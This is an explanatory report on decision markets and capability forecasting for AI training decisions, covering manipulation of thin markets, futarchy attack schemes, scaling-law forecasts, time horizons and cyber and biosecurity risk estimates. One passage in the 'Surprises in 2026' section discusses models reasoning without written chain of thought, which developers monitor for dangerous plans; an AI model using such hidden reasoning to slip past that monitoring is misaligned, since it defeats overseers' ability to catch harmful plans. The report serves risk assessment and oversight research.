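Each of these pushes cost at most 200 mana, or $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where one would have cost more. At a starting price of 50%, 200 mana buys about 381 shares under Manifold's basic pricing formula, at an average price of 52.5%. If 50% was right, the manipulator overpaid by 0.025 mana per share, or about 10 cents in total, and a trader who pushed the price back could expect to earn the same amount. Some traders may have taken the new price as information, but many probably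 didn't think correcting it was worth the trouble.

This was possible because trading was thin. The markets, many of which were about AI, had attracted an average of 27 traders and a trading volume of about 1,900 mana ($19) each. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders and more activity, and on questions that also appeared on the forecasting website Metaculus, where traders could find an outside estimate for comparison.

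If conditional markets behave the same way, a manipulator could swing the comparison between "continue" and "pause" by ten points for $4 or less, and most of the swing would last for a week. Even a small swing is enough to reverse a close decision. Manipulation would be harder if the lab put a lot of money into its markets. Rasooly and Rozzi also think that their price changes may have lasted because they were small enough to look plausible, and that larger ones might not last.

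In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), participants acting as managers could base decisions on market prices. They made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and mere suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody had manipulated the prices. A lab that disliked a market's forecast of high risk might therefore weaken the forecast's influence just by alleging that rivals had manipulated the price.

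### A market on two coins

In 2025, Manifold user Bolton Bailey tested Dynomight's argument about selection by setting up the first of the coin games from the theory section. Coin A had a 60% chance of heads and coin B had a 59% chance, but before the market closed, traders would learn how B would land.

Traders pushed B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter. Another user opened extra markets on the two coins to try to close the gap, but it remained. Dynomight concedes, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that the prices reflected the coins' true chances by the time trading closed. The experiment therefore confirmed that ordinary traders respond to the prospect of a refund as theory predicts, but the bias didn't lead to a bad choice. Nobody seems to have run the harder version, in which the choice may be made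 before the news arrives.

The newsletter compares the coin market's bias to gerrymandering, a real defect that careful design can limit. It argues that the bias needed three artificial conditions: traders knew the exact odds, news about one option arrived before the close, and the prices alone determined the choice. The first condition isn't necessary, because a buyer with only a rough idea of the odds still benefits from the refund whenever she expects informative news before the decision.

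Manifold users also played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who locked in each move before the traders bet. For each of rock, paper and scissors, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. Tumbles, who knew his own move and had a motive to mislead, could also bet until 12 hours before each round ended. Manifold won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win half of all such matches, so the result is almost no evidence about the quality of the market's decisions. It does show that a decision market can keep operating for several rounds while a hostile insider trades in it.

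### Markets that advised people

The Iowa Electronic Markets let people bet small amounts of real money on American elections. In 1996, when Bill Clinton beat the Republican nominee, Bob Dole, the markets included contracts on how Clinton would do against different possible nominees. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argued that the prices made Dole look weaker than some of the alternatives, and that the party could have used them when choosing its candidate.

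Dole's defeat doesn't prove that another Republican would have done better. Any other candidate would have had to become more popular to win the nomination, and the price of a contract on that candidate partly reflected this added popularity. The markets therefore could not show the effect of nominating someone else, though they did show that people would trade conditional contracts on a real and important choice.

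Companies have used betting markets for more routine forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials. At all three firms, the markets forecast better than company experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, although such biases generally shrank as traders gained experience.

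These results are encouraging for a lab that wants to know whether a model will be ready on time or how many customers will use it. Employees knew things that the official forecasts left out, and modest rewards got them to reveal some of that knowledge. But managers still made the decisions, so traders had less reason to try to influence those decisions through their trades, and nobody compared the firms' decisions with those they would have made without the markets. The optimism at Google also suggests that a lab's own staff might underestimate the dangers of its next model if asked to forecast them.

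### The Optimism grants

Optimism runs a blockchain network and awards grants in its own cryptocurrency, OP. In 2025, it let a market allocate some of these grants. From a list of 22 projects, it wanted to fund those that would attract the most deposits to its family of networks. The market and the Grants Council, the committee that normally decides, each chose five projects to receive 100,000 OP apiece.

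Forecasters used play money to predict how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market's five choices were:

| Project | Growth forecast by the market | Council's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 2 |
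| SuperForm | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | Outside the top 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | Outside the top 10 |

After 84 days, deposits in the market's five projects had grown by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point in the council's scoring, accounted for nearly all of the difference. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer of all the projects either side chose. Both sides picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so the comparison depends only on the three other projects each side picked.

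A commenter on Optimism's forum, apparently a council member, argued that the council made a poor control group because it had received little more than a list of names, when its usual strength is examining detailed plans. The commenter suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead. Optimism's staff answered that the council had been free to run its normal process. Either way, the trial compared the market with a council that wasn't working as it usually does.

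The market's forecasts were far too high. They added up to $239 million for the five winners, while the same reply put the actual growth at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the favourite, gained nothing, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits would count. Optimism suggests several reasons for the high forecasts, including that bad bets carried no real loss, that projects wanted to win a grant, and that a starting value of 50 million may have anchored the forecasts. The top ten forecasts all lay between $37 million and $59 million.

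The rewards may also have contributed. Forecasters competed for payments in OP, and percentage profit counted for 75% of the ranking and absolute profit for 25%, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025). Someone with a small balance could therefore do best by gambling all of it on a long shot. A company that used this formula for a market on AI risk would be paying people to take extreme positions.

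An error of this kind is a bigger problem for a forecast trigger than for a decision market. A market that overstates every option by the same factor can still rank them correctly, but a rule that pauses training at a 7% risk works only if the risk estimate is roughly accurate.

Even a correct ranking would not have shown how much growth the grants caused, because the question covered only growth with a grant. A project that was going to grow anyway would look like an excellent use of the money. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tried to isolate the effect of the grants by comparing projects on either side of the cutoff. Polynomial, in fifth place, received a grant from the market and Silo, in sixth, didn't, although their forecasts were almost identical. Projects that the market funded appeared to grow more, but once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth,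 the estimated effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

The analysis compared only five projects with 17 others, and five of those 17, including Silo, received grants of the same size from the council, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. Yet few other trials have tested whether the market's decisions changed anything. This trial had no forecast for growth without a grant, just as a trigger that considers only the risk of continuing has no forecast for pausing.

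### MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has the longest record of real decisions made with these markets. It serves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members hold tokens and jointly control a pool of money. When someone proposes a way to spend the money or a change to the rules, traders bet on what the token will be worth if the proposal passes and what it will be worth if it fails. The organisation adopts the proposal if the "pass" price is sufficiently higher than the "fail" price.

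Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counts 62 such decisions in nine organisations between November 2023 and early 2025. From May 2024 on, traders made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, or about 246 trades and $54,000 per decision. That sum is far more than the $19 in a typical market in Rasooly and Rozzi's sample, but tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. One organisation, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though Galaxy warns that some may have been hoping for free tokens.

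Use has grown since then. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That averages about $2.3 million per DAO. In late 2025, to try to address thin trading, MetaDAO began lending part of the money in each new project's ordinary trading pool to that project's decision markets, according to Pine Analytics's *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

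These figures show that organisations will let markets make real decisions and keep doing so, but not that the decisions were good. Galaxy, an investment company that itself trades cryptocurrencies, reports activity but doesn't compare the results with those of similar organisations that vote. Nobody learns what a rejected proposal would have done, either. Price is a better measure of success for a token than for a training run, because a lab that approved whatever raised its share price would ignore most of the harm that a dangerous model did to other people.

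### Do these markets need a gatekeeper?

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes five ways to get a bad proposal through a decision market. Its examples all assume that a proposal passes if the token trades at least 2% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market.

The simplest attack is to buy tokens to push up the "pass" price. Say someone asks for $1 million for consulting work that nobody needs. Traders think the token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed. To get it passed, he has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02, so he overpays by 4 cents for every token that others sell him. If they sell 10 million, he overpays by $400,000 in total to gain $1 million. If the proposal fails anyway, he gets his money back. Others would have to sell him more than 25 million tokens to make the attack unprofitable, and many holders won't sell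 over a loss of 2%.

In another attack, the proposer promises useful work but does it only if skipping it would lose him more money. He is asking for $300,000, and the work would cost him $180,000. Without the work, each token he buys to support the price is worth 3 cents less than he pays. If sceptics sell him 4 million tokens, he loses $120,000 on them, so he takes the payment and skips the work. If they sell him 10 million, skipping the work would lose him $300,000, so he does it, and the tokens become worth what he paid. A lab could similarly promise a regulator new safeguards as part of a plan to continue, support the price of "continue", and build the safeguards only if enough people bet against it.

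A proposer can also make refusal worse for the organisation. A company that provides trading services asks for $500,000 to renew a contract worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its services otherwise. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1 to 96.5 cents. The "pass" price of 99 cents is then high enough for approval, although the organisation would be better off with a policy of never paying. The prices are correct, so better-informed traders wouldn't help. An AI lab could similarly threaten to move its work to a country with weaker rules if a regulator stopped its training run.

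In the other two attacks, the proposer withholds information. He can reveal an important detail only after trading has begun, so that the "pass" price mainly reflects the cases in which the news is good. He can also leave the proposal vague. Honest proposers sometimes keep valuable details secret too, so a sceptic who bets against a vague proposal risks a large loss if the hidden details turn out to be valuable.

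The essay's remedies include enforceable promises, easier betting against a proposal, and executing some decisions at random. But someone must still reject vague proposals, spot unfair terms and punish threats, and the essay identifies no other defence that would cover all five attacks. Whoever does this can also block good proposals and let bad ones through.

One respondent to the essay considers the problem more theoretical than practical. He owns tokens in an organisation called Kleros and would value them 5% to 10% lower, rather than 1% or 2%, if a wasteful proposal passed, because he would expect more to pass. That would make attacks more expensive. If traders in the consulting example valued the token at 92 cents after approval, the proposer would overpay by 10 cents per token, and buying 10 million would be enough to wipe out his gain. The essayist asks why one bad approval should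 cause others, when it may only reveal that the organisation was already vulnerable. Neither offers data on how often such attacks succeed.

According to Blockworks, any three of MetaDAO's six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals that can't otherwise be carried out. A regulator that used markets to decide about training would similarly need people to check that "continue" and "pause" each describe a complete and enforceable plan. These people would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

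### Conditional questions about AI pauses

Forecasters on Metaculus, who earn points instead of money, have answered a pair of conditional questions on pausing AI training. They gave a 3% chance that a developer would pause because of a dangerous capability if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication (copying itself and continuing to run without human help), and a 1% chance if none did. No model passed, so Metaculus voided the first question.

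In this pair, the test result is the condition and the pause is the outcome, so the forecasts show how much people trusted developers to act on a warning. That is useful for judging an if-then commitment. The result was discouraging, since forecasters thought that even a failed safety test would raise the chance of a pause by only two percentage points. But the pair doesn't show whether a pause would reduce harm, which would require forecasts of harm conditional on whether developers pause.

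The surviving question also provided little evidence about the forecasters' accuracy. The chance of seeing no pause was 99% if the true probability of a pause was 1%, and still 90% if it was 10%. Distinguishing between those two probabilities would require a long series of similar questions.

No lab or regulator appears to have based a decision about a frontier training run on a pair of markets, one forecasting harm if the run is paused and the other forecasting harm if it continues. Traders would have little reason to bet in the pause market. Labs rarely pause, so the organiser would probably void the bets, and traders would lose the interest they could have earned on that money. The pause market would therefore have less trading, even though labs most need its forecast. A sponsor could pay traders to take part, or a lab could commission a few forecasters directly.

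Public markets on AI disasters might also meet political resistance. In 2003 the US government dropped its Policy Analysis Market, a planned market on events in the Middle East, after critics warned that terrorists could place bets to divert attention from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have let anyone bet on the place or time of an attack. A lab or regulator could avoid some of that resistance by starting with less alarming outcomes, such as the number of serious security incidents in the six months after a decision. Those outcomes would also be known soon enough to check the forecasts' accuracy.

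## Predicting a model's capabilities from planned compute

A lab can predict how capable its next model will be without asking traders. It trains a series of small models, measures how they improve with compute, and extends the curve to the planned run. The forecaster has to predict training loss from planned compute, then a test score from the loss, and then what people could do with the model from the score. Loss forecasts are usually accurate, but test score forecasts often miss by ten percentage points or more, and nobody has a tested formula for estimating real-world danger from a score.

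### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.9 means the right token typically got a probability of about 15%.

For models built to the same recipe, loss follows a power law in training compute C:

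L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since some text is unpredictable. A sets the scale of the remaining loss, and α determines how fast that loss shrinks as compute grows. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which uses such a curve to compare sets of training data, restricts α to between 0.05 and 0.60.

Suppose E is 1.5 and a model trained with 10^25.5 operations has a loss of 1.9. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above E from 0.40 to 0.318, for a total loss of 1.818. If α is actually 0.08, the total will be 1.833. The error in α changes the predicted loss by less than 1%.

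Loss is predictable partly because it is averaged over an enormous number of tokens, so chance errors cancel. Pre-training also minimises it directly, and even very small models show measurable improvements in it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this kind of curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

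OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The forecasts were good, although they excluded the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. On a task called hindsight neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

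### From loss to a test score

Suppose a lab tests its models for a dangerous ability and sets its capability threshold at a score of 80%. A model trained with 10^25 operations scores 10%, and one trained with 10^25.5 scores 25%. Forecasters usually assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve, in which the log-odds of a score s, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Here the log-odds rise from −2.20 to −1.10, which is a rate of 2.20 for every tenfold increase in compute.

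The lab plans a run of 10^26.5 operations, ten times as many as the larger of the two earlier runs. The line gives log-odds of +1.10, or a score of 75%. The score will be 61% if the true slope is 30% lower and 85% if it is 30% higher. With 100 questions on the test, chance alone gives the slope a standard error of about 37%, so the lab can't tell whether the model will cross the threshold.

Predicting the loss first, and then the score from the loss, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the score rises from 25% to 75% as the loss falls from 1.900 to 1.818. If the forecast loss is 1.818 but the actual loss is 1.833, the score will be 67% instead of 75%, so an error of less than 1% in the loss produces an error of eight percentage points in the score.

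Experiments show the same amplification. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares forecasts that use compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, and then use that loss to predict scores, with forecasts that predict scores directly from compute. It fits both kinds to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tests them on larger models. The forecasts through loss often fit the smaller models better but consistently predicted the larger ones worse.

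*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities models give to wrong answers. Loss depends on the probability of the right answer, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than that of every wrong answer. A small model that gives the right answer 30% and three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20% gets the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 40% and one wrong answer 45%, and so get the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

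The relationship can be tight in controlled conditions. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each task, whether they were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Frontier labs change much more between models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats average loss as too crude a summary and instead feeds a small neural network the model's probabilities on individual tokens and its scores so far in training.

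### When today's models score zero

A lab most wants a forecast for abilities that its current models lack. If both models in the example had scored 0%, they would have given no slope to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier in measured steps. They reveal part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token, and record how the score rises with the amount of help. Their law is

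score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor for models that can't do the task. Extra help has much the same effect as extra compute, so small models with hints reveal a part of the curve that they couldn't reach alone. To forecast a large model's unaided score, the researchers set H to zero.

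They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve's forecast was 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced that error only to 12 points. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

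This is a large improvement, but the biggest model in that series was trained with only 10^23 operations, far fewer than a frontier run uses. The 3-point result also relied on a helper model that could see the solutions. A lab can write out solutions to mathematics problems, but it may not have a solution for a new kind of cyberattack, and it may not want to write one for a biological weapon. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help with long tasks that models carry out as agents, but they haven't tested this.

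### Back-tests on frontier models

Outsiders can't train a series of models to a lab's recipe, so they work from the published scores of existing ones. Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws for this purpose in 2024. They found that one underlying factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores across benchmarks. Within a family of models, forecasters can predict this factor from compute, and each benchmark score follows an S-curve as the factor increases. But they must test some models from a new family before they can predict the rest.

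Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, back-tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the next group's scores. Some methods used Ruan and colleagues' factor as an intermediate step, and others used Elo, a rating based on users' choices between pairs of answers. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

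| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A forecast trigger requires a probability of crossing the threshold, which can be estimated from errors like these. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a central forecast of 75% means a 27% chance of scoring above 80% under the most accurate method and a 40% chance under the least accurate. A trigger set at 33% would therefore stop the run under the least accurate method but not under the most accurate.

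The release date is the better predictor in both two-step methods, probably because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it's a poor condition for a training decision, because a forecast for "a frontier model released next June" assumes that labs continue as they have been. It doesn't show what would change if a lab trained with three times the compute instead of ten times.

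Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 by predicting Elo from date, then scores from Elo. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. This was close to the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They predicted 66% on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score.

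### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in units that are easier to grasp. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve,

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long an agent can work alone.

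The frontier horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the forecast depends on the start date used to fit the trend. With its updated set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17 over the following year. The estimate also depends on the tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

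Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. At the fastest of those rates, the frontier would have reached 9.4 hours by early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and 15 hours by early April. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Mythos Preview. Progress was therefore faster than even that rate, though the interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from 2.8 to 12 hours.

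At that level the measurements also become unreliable. METR warns against relying on any reading above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to tasks that take a person a week or a year, leaves out models above the 16-hour limit. This avoids unreliable data but also removes the models most likely to reveal an acceleration.

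Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lab that set a capability threshold in hours couldn't assume that each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their models predict success on unseen tasks better than METR's.

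*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's data to forecast a plateau rather than continued exponential growth. It fitted an S-curve whose growth began to slow on June 6, 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when growth begins to slow, so this one levels off at roughly 200 minutes. It fit the existing data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. METR added Opus 4.6 to its data eleven days after the date on the preprint.

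Ge and colleagues said they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They have a point, since a forecaster in early 2026 couldn't have ruled out a plateau from the curve alone. But the episode also shows that a close fit to past data proves little. A lab choosing between curves should compare them on models released after the curves were fitted.

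### Capability indices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The paper estimates C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because some models were tested on several benchmarks, the scale can compare models that were never tested on the same one. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this scale.

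A forecast that extended the trend as of September 2024 was slightly too low for the following year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, had just arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well each predicts later data, mainly over the next six months. On three of four measures, the curve that predicted best had a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

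Epoch AI's published scores can be used to test how well a straight line through past scores predicts later ones. A line through GPT-4 (126.2 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 in June 2024) reaches 133 by August 2025, 17 points below the 150 that GPT-5 scored that month. A new way of training had arrived in the meantime. A line through o1-mini, an early reasoning model (136.6 in September 2024), and GPT-5 reaches 162.4 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. No new way of training arrived between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. Each line uses only two points, and Epoch AI calculated the scores with hindsight.

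In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends checking independent trends against each other, but comparing the index with METR's horizons doesn't help much because they aren't very independent. In Ho and colleagues' data, ability on the combined scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

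### Surprises in 2026

A specific ability can depart from its trend, as Mythos Preview's cyber ability did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was two to three months ahead. Yet Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, was on the trend for general ability. Capability thresholds usually concern specific abilities, where a jump is less likely to be averaged out.

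IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that the UK government has shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities from eight months to four. At the new rate, capabilities grow 8-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the harder benchmarks in Epoch AI's set, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. Because Astra's score is the maximum, ExploitBench can't measure further improvement in the next model.

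Researchers also underestimated how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, which matters because developers look for dangerous plans in the written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the limit of what their tests can measure, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes they had forecast for 2028.

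ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, shows how hard it is to forecast from scores near zero. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At the slope from the worked example, that gain would take more than 300 times as much compute. Compute for frontier runs grows far less than that in eight months, so either this test has a much steeper slope or most of the gain came from something other than compute.

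### Why compute is a weakening condition

The condition "if the lab trains with ten times more compute" used to describe a planned model fairly well, but it now leaves out too much of the gain from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute raises ability by about 0.39 units on their scale, while a year of better algorithms adds about 0.30 with no extra compute. If both happen, a forecaster who considers only compute would miss over two-fifths of the expected gain. The forecaster can't simply add the gain from algorithms, because estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from none to fiftyfold, with a central estimate of sixfold.

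Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted an S-curve to the early part of a run that used 100,000 hours of processor time, and the rest of the run followed it closely. It also found that some training recipes level off at lower scores than others. A lab can therefore forecast a longer run of a recipe it has already tried, but it can't tell from the compute budget how good a new recipe is.

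The tools a model is given after training affect how well it performs. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public system built on the same model scored 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard setup. Users can also let a model think for longer or make more attempts. None of this changes the training compute, and some of it happens months after the lab has made its decision.

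Outsiders often can't use compute as a condition because companies no longer publish the figure for most frontier models. A lab that knows its own plans can make a better forecast by also specifying the training recipe, the share of compute for reinforcement learning, and the tools and computing budget that users will have. However, the more detailed the description, the fewer past models resemble it, and the more the forecast depends on expert judgement.

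### From a score to a danger

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when an automatic check scored it. A high score may therefore overstate what a model can do for an attacker.

A model's capabilities can be hard to establish even after it exists, as the evidence on Mythos Preview shows. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it. Epoch AI found clear progress in exploiting flaws, but it found no benchmark for finding them in source code that still had room for higher scores. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The totals were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

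Spending may explain much of that increase, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for such work. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose code had been heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Even a forecaster who had predicted every benchmark score correctly would not have known how many new flaws the model would find.

Forecasts can also underestimate a model's practical impact. Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact. A ten-step attack, for instance, succeeds 11% of the time if each step works 80% of the time, and 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole sequences of this kind. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable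 networks, while the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Other dangers are too rare for tests to catch. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing it, but it will happen about 100 times in a service that handles 100 million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test request is to trigger the behaviour, and extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Its forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. The method requires a finished model, so it can inform a decision to release a model but not a decision to train it.

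### How much warning a forecast gives

Suppose pre-training takes 100 days and post-training another 50. Some forecasters train a series of small models using about 1% of the planned compute, or roughly a day on the same chips. The lab could have its forecast before the run starts, about five months before the model is finished.

Once the run is under way, the lab can replace some of the small models with early versions of the real one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted scores at step 1.4 million from versions saved up to step 80,000. In the 100-day run, the equivalent of step 80,000 comes on day 6, which leaves more than four and a half months. Halfway through pre-training, the lab has a much stronger model to test and still has 100 days left, though METR needs at least one to two weeks of that time for a time-horizon evaluation.

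These early versions can also be misleading, because much of a model's ability may appear late in development. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at cyberattacks as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was better by the equivalent of four to five months of ordinary progress. A lab that judged the danger from the early version would have underestimated it.

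Labs can make trend forecasts at any time, but the errors can be longer than the warning the forecasts give. A lab that used the cyber trend to decide when to add safeguards would have been seven months late for Mythos Preview, longer than the five months in the example. It could instead require safeguards whenever a planned model comes within seven months of a threshold. Seven months is about 8 points on Epoch AI's general index, more than the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the lab would often have to act a full model generation early.

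## Forecasts of AI capabilities and harm by experts, forecasters and AI systems

No tested formula turns a benchmark score into a probability of harm, so researchers ask people to estimate it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the study closest to what a lab would need. The institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities or if companies and governments took certain precautions.

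### The biological risk study

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed experiments. The two safeguards are company measures that stop users from getting around models' restrictions on dangerous help, and a law requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The question covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Together, the safeguards are forecast to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the ability adds to the annual risk of such an epidemic, which would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. A lab couldn't get the whole benefit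 alone, because it can't pass the law. The study can help a lab decide about safeguards, but it can't inform a decision to pause training because the institute reports no figure for a pause.

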